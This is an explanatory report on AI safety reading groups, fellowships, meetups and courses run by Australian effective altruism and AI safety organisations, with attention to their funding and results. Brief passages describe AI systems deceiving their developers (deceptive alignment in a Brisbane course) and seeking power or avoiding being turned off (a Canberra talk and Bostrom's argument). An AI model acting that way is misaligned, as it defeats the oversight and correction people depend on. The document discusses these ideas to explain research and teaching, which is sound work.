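# AI safety reading groups and events in Australian effective altruism groups

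## How AI safety became an activity of Australian effective altruism groups

Volunteers run most AI safety reading groups and events in Australia, some through effective altruism groups and others through the AI safety groups that developed alongside them. AI safety here means research, policy and organising meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Since about 2021, these groups have held weekly discussions, talks, hackathons, workshops and fellowships in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Canberra and Perth. Most of the evidence about them comes from their organisers, often in funding applications, so the figures warrant some caution.

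Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare causes before choosing a charity or career, and many rank AI near the top. They reason that AI systems more capable than people, with goals that differ from ours, could do damage on the scale of human extinction and may arrive within decades. They also argue that because few people work on the problem, one more person should make a bigger difference there than in a crowded field. Other members prioritise global health or animals, and Australian EA groups have always included both.

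A local group serves one city or university and is run by volunteers or with a little funding. It usually offers an introductory reading course, talks, social events and conversations about careers. Membership can look large on paper (EA Sydney's Facebook group had more than 1,200 members in 2022), but only a handful of people organise the activities. The groups also supply volunteers for EAGx, the movement's regional conferences.

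### A curriculum that volunteers could run

AI safety spread through these groups partly because a course on it already existed. Richard Ngo, who by 2022 worked on AI governance at OpenAI, created the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum in January 2021. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

A local organiser advertises an application form to computer science students and sorts the applicants into groups of four to six, each with a facilitator. Participants spend about two and a half hours on readings and exercises before each weekly meeting, then discuss them for an hour and a half. The facilitator needs to know the readings and has a written guide to work from, but does not lecture and need not be a researcher. Participants need no background in machine learning.

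Over a semester, the alignment version of the course moved from an introduction to machine learning, through the argument that AGI could threaten human survival, to proposed remedies. These included inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers what people want from their behaviour, and reward modelling, where developers train one model to predict human judgements and use its scores to train another. They also included scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on work that people cannot easily check, and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would pursue goals. The last topic was careers in the field, which suggests that the organisers hoped participants would go on to work in it.

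The EA group in Cambridge, England, ran an online version that anyone could join, so a group without a facilitator could advertise that one. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of the Cambridge programme, later took over the courses and ran them under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. By late 2025 it had replaced the semester-long syllabus with shorter courses, including AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety.

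In 2022, organisers of student groups overseas argued that reading groups of this sort were a low-effort way to find future AI safety workers. They said a computer science student who wasn't interested by the words "effective altruism" might still sign up to learn about deep learning, and a single group could attract dozens of participants. Publicising the online course might take an organiser a couple of hours. Among more than 80 EA university groups worldwide, the organisers knew of only 16 with substantial AI safety activities, a count they revised to about 30 by November 2022. Nine universities, all in North America or Britain, had run the alignment course in the previous semester.

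Those numbers cover groups and enrolments, not how many participants went on to work in AI safety or would have done so anyway, and the organisers were describing programmes that had only just finished. The organisers saw a risk that a badly run group could give students a poor impression of the subject or interest them in building AGI faster. One critic within the movement objected that fewer than 1% of a group's members would be able to get jobs in the field, which is a weak basis for a lasting community.

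Later experience was mixed. Organisers at the University of British Columbia in Canada, which had no faculty interested in AI safety and no significant AI safety organisation nearby, found that members did not believe in the subject's importance strongly enough to study it unpaid while applying for jobs. Their account, *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, adds that people often need months or years of exposure before they take in the arguments. Some organisers have since narrowed their aim. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* recommends selective programmes for graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, assuming that there may be no time to train first-year undergraduates.

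### Separate groups in Sydney and Melbourne

Australian organisers set up separate AI safety groups while the EA groups carried on. Chris Leong, the central figure in the early years, co-founded the regional community organisation, AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AIS ANZ), with Yanni Kyriacos, a marketing strategist. One of its first activities was a seven-week residency in a Sydney co-working office, which began in January 2022. The announcement, *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship*, invited people from both countries to bring a technical, policy or movement-building project, or just to study.

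Melbourne followed within months, when Leong posted news of the launch of AI Safety Melbourne on 9 June 2022. In *AI Safety Melbourne Launch*, Ethan EJ Watkins offered a free dinner at a city restaurant to anyone interested, with no experience required. The group now lists presentations, discussions, hackathons and submissions to government among its activities. AI Safety Sydney describes itself more narrowly, as a group for people interested in preventing existential risk from AI. In *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand*, Leong described both as local groups of the regional organisation.

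The new groups grew out of effective altruism. In late 2022 the small team at AIS ANZ included a co-founder of EA Canberra and an intern who had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The charity Good Ancestors, which now leads the national advocacy effort, was then opening a shared office in Sydney for EA projects. AI Safety Support, which coached people trying to enter the field, used the office. When Leong travelled to Canberra for an EAGx conference, EA Canberra and the EA group at the Australian National University were the obvious partners for a side event, and *Casual AI Safety Meetup* lists both as collaborators.

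Three kinds of group often appear on the same poster. EA Canberra and EA University of Melbourne are effective altruism groups, for which AI is one cause among several. AIS ANZ and the AI safety groups in Sydney and Melbourne deal only with AI, though much of their leadership and money came through effective altruism. Student clubs such as Responsible AI Development (RAID), which is active at the University of Melbourne, are independent. They sometimes work with the AI safety groups and sometimes with others. RAID held the *DSCubed x RAID Careers in AI Safety Panel* with DSCubed, a data science club. Students can attend such an event without joining effective altruism or having heard of it.

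People move easily between the groups. Zac Broeren was president and education director of EA University of Melbourne between 2022 and 2024, then took a part-time technical course that AIS ANZ created. He now helps run that course and the Sydney co-working space.

### AIS ANZ from spare-time project to paid post

The organisation's documents give inconsistent dates for when it began. In a 2025 funding proposal, Kyriacos wrote that he and Leong ran it part-time from 2022 to April 2024, but later on the same page he dated this first phase to 2021–2023. Applications for the Sydney fellowship closed in December 2021, so work had started by then, possibly under another name.

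The two founders together usually spent less than ten hours a week on it. According to Kyriacos, in that time they tried more than 15 kinds of event, facilitated at least three AI Safety Fundamentals courses, ran two retreats, started local chapters in Brisbane and Melbourne, and joined Good Ancestors in two advocacy campaigns. The newsletter reached 118 subscribers.

In May 2024 Kyriacos became full-time director, funded until May 2025 by the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker for work on risks to humanity's long-run future. Leong moved on to other interests. By late March 2025 the newsletter had 454 subscribers and the organisation had 12 volunteers, and Kyriacos had held about 75 calls with people who wanted career advice, a volunteer role or a partnership. He took the growth as proof that a full-time post multiplies impact.

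The comparison partly supports him. The newsletter gained 336 subscribers in eleven months, nearly three times as many as in the whole part-time period. But by his figures, the Facebook group grew from 294 members at the end of the first phase to 478 before the full-time work began, so some of the growth came before the salary. The figures measure how many people the organisation could reach, which is reasonable for a community organiser to track, but they don't measure how many of those people became researchers or whether risk fell.

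With the grant about to end, Kyriacos asked donors for US$121,070 to cover another twelve months. He wrote that if the money did not arrive within two months, AIS ANZ would have to stop full-time operations and go back to relying on volunteers. About US$96,000 of the request was for his salary (A$150,000, slightly less than he had earned in a corporate job three years before). The remaining US$25,070 was for marketing and running costs, including a 20% margin for unexpected expenses.

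Kyriacos's *AI Safety*, a longer version of the same proposal, set targets for most of the activities, such as 966 newsletter subscribers and at least ten people at each city's monthly meetup. Targets for the share of career-advice callers who changed jobs and the number of successful grant applications were still to be announced, although these are among the results a donor might care about most.

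Yanni Kyriacos does not seem to have received the money through Manifund, the donation website where he posted the request. On 30 November 2026 his Manifund profile showed two project donations, US$5,167 for a co-working space and US$14,901 for the technical course, and nothing towards the US$121,070. Another donor may have paid some of it elsewhere. He has left the post, and the call for 2026 applicants to TARA, the technical course, described him as its founder and director, who had "previously co-founded and led" AIS ANZ.

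AIS ANZ continued to run events after his departure. In March 2026 it hosted a careers event with RAID, and PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of the most advanced AI, took part. Later that year AIS ANZ held an online panel to help people respond to a parliamentary inquiry into AI before submissions closed on 14 September. Sydney AI Safety Space organised the *Sydney Watch Party* for residents to watch the panel together. AIS ANZ's two-day *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026*, in Christchurch, had Emma Humphrey and Michael Kerrison as hosts. The listings for the panel and the conference include hosts and speakers but no director, so it is unclear whether AIS ANZ has a paid head.

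EA Funds has announced that the Long-Term Future Fund, an earlier source of salary funding, is also closing. It has launched a Transformative AI Fund with a seed grant of about $1 million. The new fund takes applications from individuals and from new and existing organisations.

### The Sydney hub

In *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*, Kyriacos asked for US$5,167 to lease eight desks for a co-working space at the University of Sydney's research commercialisation centre for March and April 2025, while he looked for the US$31,002 that a full year would cost. The centre had offered to pay half the running costs. He hoped for at least 30 different members in the first year and for at least five joint projects or job changes that would not have happened otherwise.

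Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the AI safety research programme MATS and gives out grants through Manifund, paid the whole amount. He explained in a comment under the proposal that the price was low, that shared offices in London and California had produced useful organisations, and that MATS had accepted about 12 Australians, who did well. But he worried that Sydney might not have enough strong researchers or new organisations to fill the office, and he knew of no dedicated AI safety research group at the university. Kidd disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to AIS ANZ and had spoken at its careers conference.

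The hub opened in March 2025 and soon changed hands. It is now the Sydney AI Safety Space, at Broad Church in the inner suburb of Chippendale, and its directors are Broeren and Hunter Jay. Jay is a software engineer who also lobbies on AI safety. In 2026 he complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that ministers were ignoring the physical dangers of advanced AI. Good Ancestors is the space's fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and administers the space's grants.

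According to the Sydney AI Safety Space, a fund for AI safety projects gave it $38,000 in June 2025, and Brayden McLean of the AI company Anthropic gave $10,000 a year later. Membership rose from 10 in June 2025 to 17 in April 2026 and has since passed 20, and about eight desks are in use on average. These figures can't be compared directly with Kyriacos's target of 30, which counted everyone who joined over a year, but the space clearly has regular users. Its organisers claim some credit for Lyptus Research, which studies AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because the people behind it were working separately at the space before they began working together. It is plausible that sharing an office helped, but the organisers made this claim while raising money, and Jay sits on the Lyptus board.

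Desks cost more now than in the first plan. The organisers expect to spend about US$56,000 in the coming year and recover about US$14,000 from member fees, although they advertise the space as free. They have asked donors for at least US$20,000 to keep it open until July 2027. With US$86,000, they would also hire a part-time manager and make up to twelve grants of A$6,000 to people starting new projects, similar to BlueDot's rapid grants. The donation page does not yet show whether they will raise the money. The organisers say one way the space could fail is if its members leave for other centres, especially San Francisco.

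## Student reading groups, talks and hackathons in Brisbane, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth

Student groups reach people earlier than co-working spaces do, often before they have chosen an honours topic or applied for a first job. The groups' ties to effective altruism vary by campus, and some say they have none.

### University of Queensland

Two student groups at the University of Queensland (UQ), in Brisbane, have run courses on AI safety. The first was the EA group, which in 2024 divided its work between AI safety, animal advocacy and general community building. Lily Stelling, a mathematics honours student, led the AI safety part. She had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA projects. She had just run a technical course using BlueDot's curriculum, and had organised talks by Jordan Taylor and Ryan Kidd, two Brisbane people who had gone into AI safety. Kidd, the MATS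 co-director who later paid for the Sydney hub's first desks, had run the UQ EA group for about three years during his physics doctorate.

The group received about $120 a year from subscriptions and $300 to $500 in student grants. Its two lead organisers both had paid jobs outside EA, and in Manifund's *Volunteer stipend for EA Brisbane and EA University of Queensland* they asked donors for a stipend so they could work fewer hours at those jobs. Miles Whiticker, who led the other two streams, had run 11 events in six months, each with 3 to 25 students, and 9 on average. The request has no such figures for Stelling's course.

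The second group is the Queensland AI Safety Initiative (QuASI), which describes itself as student-led and covers technical safety and policy. QuASI does not mention effective altruism in its self-description, and the EA group did not mention QuASI when it asked for funding. It is unclear whether one grew out of the other.

QuASI's main program is an eight-week reading fellowship in technical AI safety. Participants meet on campus for two hours a week. They spend the first hour reading research papers in silence and the second discussing them with a facilitator who has some experience of AI safety research. QuASI provides dinner, and participants don't need to prepare. The topics include deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want while pursuing a different goal, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The fellowship is meant for science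 and engineering students, machine learning researchers who might change fields, and managers who want to understand the research better, but applicants from other disciplines can also join. QuASI has a separate AI policy fellowship, which also meets for two hours a week.

QuASI participants read during the session, whereas the AGI Safety Fundamentals format has participants prepare beforehand. Over eight weeks, a QuASI participant reads for 8 hours and has 8 hours of discussion, compared with 20 hours of reading and 12 of discussion in the older format. But everyone at QuASI starts the discussion having just read the same text, so the facilitator doesn't have to bring unprepared people up to date, and students who have had a busy week can still take part.

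The main drawback is a lack of depth. An hour is enough for a short paper or part of a long one, but it leaves little time to work through the mathematics or reread confusing passages. Organisers in Toronto advertised *AI Governance High Energy Reading Group 6* as suitable for people with busy schedules and chose fairly short readings for that reason, though anyone who wanted to could read ahead.

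The University of British Columbia (UBC) group used almost the same format as QuASI, including the dinner. It received 58 applications in its first term and accepted 32. According to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, retention was strong for a university group, and the organisers thought the free meals might explain it. The rest of the format may have helped too, but a group that introduces both at once can't separate their effects.

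### University of Melbourne

The student EA club, EA Unimelb, runs courses, career events and socials, and raises money for charities. It names existential risks as a popular EA cause, alongside global poverty, climate change and animal suffering. Its eight-week Scholars Program covers how to use a career and other resources to improve the world, so it is a general introduction to EA rather than an AI safety course. The programme for the club's 1 May event, UMSU's *Effective Altruism Presentation Night* (2026), listed an AI-related talk on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy, such as walking or picking things up, are often the hardest to build into machines. Other members were to speak about veganism and where the main causes overlap.

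RAID has broader aims than an AI safety group. It wants to teach students with no experience to develop AI tools for fields such as medicine and law, to form project teams, and to prepare members for AI competitions. It also holds debates about responsible use and tries to bring together students who understand the technology with those who understand the ethics. RAID's practical projects are far from building AGI, but someone who joins to learn programming may have no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

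RAID's visible link to effective altruism is small. It has a group page, *Responsible AI Development Club (University of Melbourne)*, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The page lists 11 past events, including a welcome party and coffee catch-ups. It helps EA members find the club but doesn't make it an EA group.

The most ambitious student event in Melbourne was a hackathon, a short event at which people form teams and try to build or test something. RAID ran it on 7 and 8 October 2023 with AI Safety Melbourne and Timaeus, a new research organisation. It was about developmental interpretability, a line of research that Daniel Murfet and his collaborators were pioneering at the university.

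Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. A network starts with more or less random settings, and training adjusts them millions of times until the answers improve. Many researchers study the finished network, but those working on developmental interpretability study how it changes during training. They look for phase transitions, the points at which the network's internal organisation changes in kind, as water does when it freezes. If they could detect these reliably, they might be able to tell when a model acquired a skill or a harmful tendency, and eventually which part of the network was responsible.

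The theory behind this work, singular learning theory, provides the local learning coefficient, a rough measure of how complicated the network's current solution is. A change in the coefficient can show that the network has reorganised internally even when its test results look much the same.

Participants did not need to know any of this beforehand, although AI Safety Melbourne recommended experience with Python and PyTorch, the usual programming tools for machine learning. They worked from ten until five on both days and could join online. The organisers supplied an introduction, a list of open problems and demonstration programs to run and modify.

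Timaeus held a demo day in November for people to show work in progress. Its February 2024 progress report describes both events but names no project that came out of the hackathon. The report lists four papers, two of them mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus launched in late October, and connects none of them with the hackathon. By the time of the report, Timaeus staff, Melbourne academics and independent researchers had found that a small language model, with about three million parameters, learned in distinct stages, some of them hidden until the researchers measured the coefficient. The stages were not always sudden, so the researchers began to call them developmental stages instead of phase transitions. Timaeus said it most lacked senior researchers who could set directions, and a weekend hackathon for beginners was unlikely to supply them.

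It is hard to get students to do projects. The UBC organisers tried twice with people from their introductory course. They first offered an optional project during the mid-term break, and a few participants expressed interest but nobody did one. They then ran a small hackathon in the week before final exams, without mentors, and two people came. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* attributes these results to the timing, the lack of mentoring and the decision to make projects an extra. The next organisers planned to build a project into each course and give students well-defined ideas. The Melbourne event was better designed, because its hosts had prepared problems in advance and had an active research group behind them, but they have not published how many people attended.

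On Monday 6 May 2024, RAID and DSCubed held their two-hour careers panel on campus and on Zoom. The speakers came from universities and industry, and the advertised topics were AI ethics research, decisions in AI development and the difficulties of a career in AI safety.

The university was also the planned venue for an *AI Safety Unconference* shortly before an EAGx Australia conference in Melbourne. Attendees at an unconference set the programme when they arrive, by proposing sessions to lead or join, voting on them and dividing up the rooms. This one had a free lunch followed by four one-hour sessions, and the organisers hoped that people from around the country would find mentors and start joint projects. The format suits people who already have a project to talk about. Newcomers may get less from it, since the UBC organisers found that newcomers at unstructured events often felt lost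 and did not know whom to approach.

### Australian National University

EA ANU, the student group at the Australian National University in Canberra, has only one documented AI safety event, the meetup that Leong organised with the group and EA Canberra. It was a casual evening with dinner and no set reading.

EA ANU's page on the EA Forum, *Effective Altruism Australian National University*, lists 57 past events. According to *Effective Altruism*, a page on the website of the student association (ANUSA), the club offers talks, study sessions, career workshops and bushwalks, and its members' interests include the long-term survival of life on earth. AI may well have come up at some of those events, but there is no sign of a reading group on it, and in September 2025 the club had no events planned.

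In 2024 the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, a philosophy research group at ANU, held a one-day colloquium on catastrophic AI risk. It was not an EA event. Its starting point was that leaders of almost all the major AI companies had warned in 2023 that advanced AI could endanger society, yet a year later all of those companies were trying to build AGI. MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024) has abstracts for three talks, which came to quite different conclusions.

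Seth Lazar, of ANU, separated the risks of existing systems and their gradual improvements from those that would arise only after a major scientific breakthrough. He argued for working on the first group first, even if systems that followed a breakthrough would be more dangerous, because people have to understand a technology before they can make it safer at a reasonable cost. For the hypothetical systems, he recommended resilient institutions and research communities that could adapt as knowledge grew. This is sensible if progress is slow enough for institutions to adapt, but there could be little time to learn if gradual improvements are enough to produce very dangerous systems.

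Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, of Rutgers University, examined the argument that AI systems might seek power, which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to develop. A system with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody could turn it off, so a sufficiently capable system might try to gain power over people even though no one had asked it to. Kirk-Giannini reassessed this argument in light of other philosophers' challenges to its assumptions and still found cause for serious concern.

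David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, argued against the singularity hypothesis that AI systems that improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than the average person. The hypothesis depends on each improvement making the next one easy enough for growth to continue. Growth slows if the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than the system's ability to find them. Thorstad argued that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers had not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. He and Kirk-Giannini could both be right, since a system might seek power without having improved itself quickly.

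The colloquium did not resolve whether catastrophic risk should have priority over the more predictable harms of AI. Students might reasonably want an answer before they choose a career in AI safety.

### Perth

AI safety meetups appeared at Perth's universities in 2026. Max McWhae organises the Perth AI Safety Meetup. In April, it had 29 members and eight upcoming events on Meetup, a website for local gatherings. One of its first events was a Friday lunch at Hackett Café, listed as affiliated with the University of Western Australia's Effective Altruism Club and AI Club. A similar lunch at Curtin University's tavern has almost the same description but no stated tie to either club. Both listings direct people to the AIS ANZ website.

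There is no curriculum, and people who are merely curious are welcome. A lunch teaches less than an eight-week course but is easier to keep going, because one person can book a table and nobody has to facilitate. The 29 members are people who joined a page, so attendance at the lunches could be much lower.

### Attendance and results

EA at UQ seems to be the only campus group that has published attendance figures, and those cover its general events. The EA Forum shows a count of past events for RAID and EA ANU. None of the groups has published how many people finish a course.

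A few volunteers at the UBC group tracked applications and attendance, and asked participants in its introductory course how strongly they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average score rose from 3.41 after the first session to 3.69 after the last, while the median stayed at 3.5. Twenty-two people answered the first time and 16 the second. The answers were anonymous, so the small rise could mean that some participants became more interested, or just that less interested people had left. The organisers knew of about seven former participants working in AI safety, and guessed that the group had influenced some of them. An Australian group could run the same survey in five minutes, and would learn more if it could match each person's two answers.

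### Disagreement over existential risk

Not everyone in Australian effective altruism accepts the argument for treating AI safety as urgent. Ryan Kidd and James Fodor discussed it in front of an audience at the EAGxAustralia conference in 2023, and the organisers later released a 56-minute recording, *Is AI an existential risk?* (Kidd and Fodor, 2024). Both appear in it as committed members of the movement. Kidd is deeply concerned about existential risk in the near term. Fodor, then a doctoral student with degrees in physics, economics and neuroscience, emphasises causes such as global poverty and animal welfare.

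Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes the best-known case for Kidd's concern. AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before people had time to react, which Bostrom calls a fast takeoff. High intelligence would not guarantee good values, and a system with the wrong goals would have the reasons to seek power that Kirk-Giannini discussed in Canberra. People might not get a second chance to correct such a system, so they should work on the problem before one exists. That is a good reason to train more researchers now, as Kidd does at MATS.

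Fodor had answered Bostrom in 2018 in a five-part series beginning with *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*. He argued against a fast takeoff and questioned Bostrom's account of what an AI would be motivated to do. The speed of takeoff matters because in a slow one people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. In later parts he considers whether work on alignment is tractable and whether expected-value arguments can justify it. These arguments multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Human extinction would be so bad that even a tiny probability of it can seem to outweigh the needs of people and animals alive today. Critics object that almost any speculative danger could take priority in this way.

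In *Line Goes Up?* (2025), Fodor disputed the evidence that AI is close to human ability. He argued that benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models, are a very poor guide to general competence. A model can do well on a test because its training data included similar questions, then fail at a slightly different task. His examples were GPT-4 and o3, and models have improved greatly since then. His warning about test scores still holds, but it applies less to evidence from the practical work that models now do.

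The disagreement affects what a student EA club should do with its few volunteers. If Kidd is right, helping even one capable student into AI safety could be worth more than a year of general events. Fodor's view implies that a club that moves most of its effort to AI will neglect problems it could do more about. The UQ group avoided choosing by giving AI safety and animal advocacy separate organisers.

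## City meetups, the Sydney fellowship and a part-time technical course

People who finish an introductory reading group can go on to a monthly meetup, a short online programme, a summer fellowship or a 14-week technical course. Chris Leong or Yanni Kyriacos, the co-founders of AIS ANZ, started each one. Nearly all the published results come from the two of them and their colleagues, several of whom were asking for money or recruiting participants at the time.

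### Meetups and one-off events

Volunteers run the meetups. They book a venue, pay for food and drink, claim the money back and greet whoever turns up. Kyriacos's *Year 2 Funding Proposal* reports that more than 350 different people took part over nine months in 2024 and 2025, in Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Brisbane, Auckland and Wellington. He estimates that more than 700 pairs of people met through the events, at a cost of US$3,600 in food, drink and marketing, or about US$5 per pair.

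The number of connections is an estimate. In an earlier calculation, Kyriacos assumed that an average meetup had ten people, half of them new. Five newcomers a month in each of five cities over eight months made 200 people, and he assumed that each met three others, which gave 600 connections at $6 each. The later figures don't follow from this method. Even if all six cities had held a meetup in each of the nine months, there would have been only 270 newcomers, not 350. Food for those meetups would have cost $4,050 at the $75 he allowed for each, but the total was still $3,600. Some meetups may have been larger or cheaper than he assumed.

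The cost per connection also leaves out everyone's time. Kyriacos was on a full-time salary while the meetups ran, and he wrote that they would have been impossible without the volunteers. If he spent a tenth of his time on them, nine months of that work would be worth US$7,200 at the US$96,000 a year he later requested, and the cost per connection would triple to about US$15. That may still be good value, depending on what people do after they meet, which the figures don't cover.

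The first AI Safety Careers Conference, in November 2024, had 15 speakers on technical and policy work and sold out four and a half weeks early. Ninety people had said they would come, according to the application Kyriacos wrote for the technical course, and his later proposal gives attendance as "55+". The conference received a recommendation score of 89% in feedback.

Kyriacos suggested that the conference had possibly created more than 100 connections, if each person met at least three new people. But multiplying 55 attendees by three counts each connection twice, so the correct number is about 83. To reach 100, each person would have had to meet between three and four others on average, which is quite possible at a conference. He seems to have allowed for double counting in his estimate of 110 to 215 connections from four online networking sessions with 43 attendees. That is roughly the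 range you get if everyone met five people and you count each pair either once or twice.

A series of online sessions with hiring managers had more concrete results. Fourteen people attended the session about LawAI, a legal research institute, and 31 watched the recording. Kyriacos wrote that it contributed to more than 65 applications from the region, though at least 20 of those applicants can't have seen it unless people watched together. The series also helped one candidate reach a work trial at another organisation. AIS ANZ stopped running the series because it took too much staff time.

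Some events are only for people already involved. Kerrison's *AI Safety Unconference Melbourne 2025* describes an event capped at about 50 people, who were asked to know the fundamentals and be working in AI safety or moving into it. Accepted applicants then had to buy a ticket to show that they meant to take part. At a meetup, by contrast, about half the people may be there for the first time.

### Five weeks online

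In January and February 2023, AIS ANZ ran an online Summer Program for people who had already completed an AI safety course, bootcamp or retreat, or read a book on the subject. It took about four and a half hours a week, or five and a half with the optional talks. Participants joined small teams, looked into a new topic each week and reported to the other teams on Thursday evening, sometimes as a debate. They also led a two-hour discussion on Saturdays.

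The first topic was how anyone can know whether an approach to alignment is working. The second week covered how quickly AI might surpass people, including the "sharp left turn", the idea that a system's abilities could suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour did not. Participants then compared empirical with theoretical research. In the fourth week they discussed OpenAI and whether safety research can do harm by helping companies build more powerful systems. They finished by evaluating one alignment approach themselves.

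Leong, the main organiser, wanted participants to form their own views of what needed to be done. This is harder than learning the standard arguments, and introductory courses usually leave little time for it. The programme may have been the second edition of his Sydney fellowship, which was also online. The fellowship's organisers now consider that edition much less effective than the first, though they call this a subjective judgement.

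### The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship

The 2022 fellowship was a pilot that ran for seven weeks from 10 January. Leong and his co-organiser, James Dao, gave fellows desks in a WeWork office, speakers, social events, some mentoring, and free lunches on the two main days of the week. They expected fellows to come in four days a week, or three if they needed to earn money. Leong was unsure which mentors he could find, so he mostly advertised non-research projects. He particularly hoped two people would study what AI safety in Australia and New Zealand lacked, and then organise something to fill the gap.

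Much of this did not go to plan. The Long-Term Future Fund decided on funding very late, so the first advertisements were vague about what fellows would receive. The fellowship began at the peak of the Omicron wave of Covid, and Leong spent the first few weeks in isolation while Dao did more of the work than either had expected. Only one New Zealander applied. Leong had also offered free desks to AI professionals who would share their knowledge with the fellows, but nobody applied, and the friend he persuaded to take one stayed home to avoid the virus.

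Leong and Dao accepted all five applicants. Only one had a research project. The others spent the time working out what to do next, which the application form had not listed as a project. Two had just finished honours degrees and were about to begin doctorates, and Leong thought it would be silly to distract them with something less important. Two more were considering changing careers. Leong sent a survey a few weeks after the fellowship ended and received few replies.

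Leong expected most of the benefit to come from two fellows who had been interested in AI safety but had done little about it. During the programme they spoke to careers advisers and attended a conference on existential risk, and afterwards they applied for EA funding. He gave the more experienced fellows much of the credit for getting them involved.

The 2026 edition ran in person at the Sydney AI Safety Space from 10 January to 1 March. It was less demanding than the pilot. Fellows had to attend on Saturdays from 10 am to 6 pm and could also come in on one weekday. The organisers, Leong and machine learning engineer Jack Payne, suggested committing 13 to 18 hours a week, including meals and 5 to 10 hours of project work. On a typical Saturday, fellows prepared for half an hour, held a two-hour discussion, questioned a speaker, had lunch and a mentoring session, and worked on their projects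 for the rest of the afternoon. They then received three weeks of remote support to help them finish their projects.

The fellowship had no fixed curriculum, and the organisers chose discussion topics to suit the group. They wanted technical researchers, policy people and entrepreneurs, but expected everyone to know some machine learning, such as what gradient descent is (adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors). Fellows also had to know the main arguments about AI risk, such as the orthogonality thesis (that high intelligence does not guarantee good values). The fellowship provided no stipend or accommodation, so fellows needed savings, flexible work or somewhere to live in Sydney.

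According to the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, three of the five original fellows now work in AI safety. A fourth co-founded an existential-risk organisation that still exists, but has since moved on to other work. Several participants from the online edition also work in the field. The fellowship warns on its website that this is "certainly not counterfactual impact" (the difference a programme makes compared with what would have happened without it) and that jobs in AI safety have become much more competitive. At least two of the first five already had doctoral places, and all five were keen enough to apply for a last-minute programme with uncertain funding, so some would probably have reached the field anyway.

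The Sydney AI Safety Space confirms that it hosted the 2026 fellowship programme and provided food and amenities, but it does not say how many fellows took part or describe their projects. It is too early to judge the fellows' careers.

### A technical course on Saturdays

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches the practical work of AI safety research, which is mostly writing code. It uses the curriculum of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a selective, full-time, five-week course in Britain. To attend ARENA, an Australian has to take more than a month off work and move overseas. Kyriacos proposed a version that people could fit around a job. He estimated that flights and accommodation would have made a local bootcamp five to ten times as expensive.

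His targets, set before the course began, were for at least 80% of participants to finish, more than a quarter of final projects to be good enough to publish, and more than half of participants to move into AI safety roles within 12 months. He also hoped the course would supply staff for a government AI safety institute, which Australia did not yet have.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, who later funded the first desks at the Sydney hub, paid the full US$14,901. He had spoken to students and software engineers in Australia who wanted to learn these skills but couldn't leave for a month. His reservations were that Kyriacos had not yet found a teaching assistant and that graduates might use what they learned to make AI more powerful instead of safer. Kidd also pointed out that Australians can get British and American work visas fairly easily. This helps the graduates, but a successful course may lead people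 to move to London and San Francisco instead of building up research in Australia.

The first cohorts met in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline by Meeting People Where They Are* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) describes Saturday sessions that ran from 9:30 to 5:00 each week and began with an hour's lecture. Participants then programmed in pairs, changing partners each week, with remote help from a teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm. They also studied for about three and a half hours during the week. The organisers did not match partners by ability, hoping that people would learn from each other, but some participants felt that the differences in ability held them back.

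The first three weeks covered neural networks and how to train them. Weeks four to eight covered transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and how to work out what happens inside one. Participants used sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a network's tangled internal activity into distinct features that a person can recognise. They found the eighth week hardest. It covered OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which researchers study to see whether it keeps track of the board. The next three weeks covered evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and the last three were for projects.

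TARA took about a week to cover one day of the ARENA curriculum, and the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers therefore left out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Several participants asked for it afterwards. The gap is significant because developers use reinforcement learning heavily to train current models.

### The first cohort's results

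The organisers admitted 21 of the 46 applicants, based only on their written applications. The course took up 14 Saturdays, and 19 participants (90%) finished it, well above the target. Each participant paid a bond of A$150 and got back A$165 after attending at least ten sessions and completing a project. The bond may have encouraged people to finish, although it is not much money for a software engineer.

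The course cost A$18,880, or A$899 for each person admitted and A$994 for each who finished. Two venues were free, including a company office in Melbourne that EA Melbourne helped to arrange. The organisers either volunteered or had other grants, and they later added a note saying that the cost would otherwise have been much higher. Gardner-Challis and Castaing put the course's quality at 70% or more of that of existing programmes, but did not explain how it was measured.

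All 19 graduates answered the final survey. Fifteen (79%) were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before the course, and one was less motivated, mainly because the material was so difficult. When TARA recruited for 2026, it advertised the figure for the same cohort as 89%, without explaining the difference. Seven graduates thought the length of the course was about right, seven found it a little too long and five a little too short. The organisers took this to mean that 14 weeks was a good length, which is a reasonable compromise, though most of the group would have preferred a different length.

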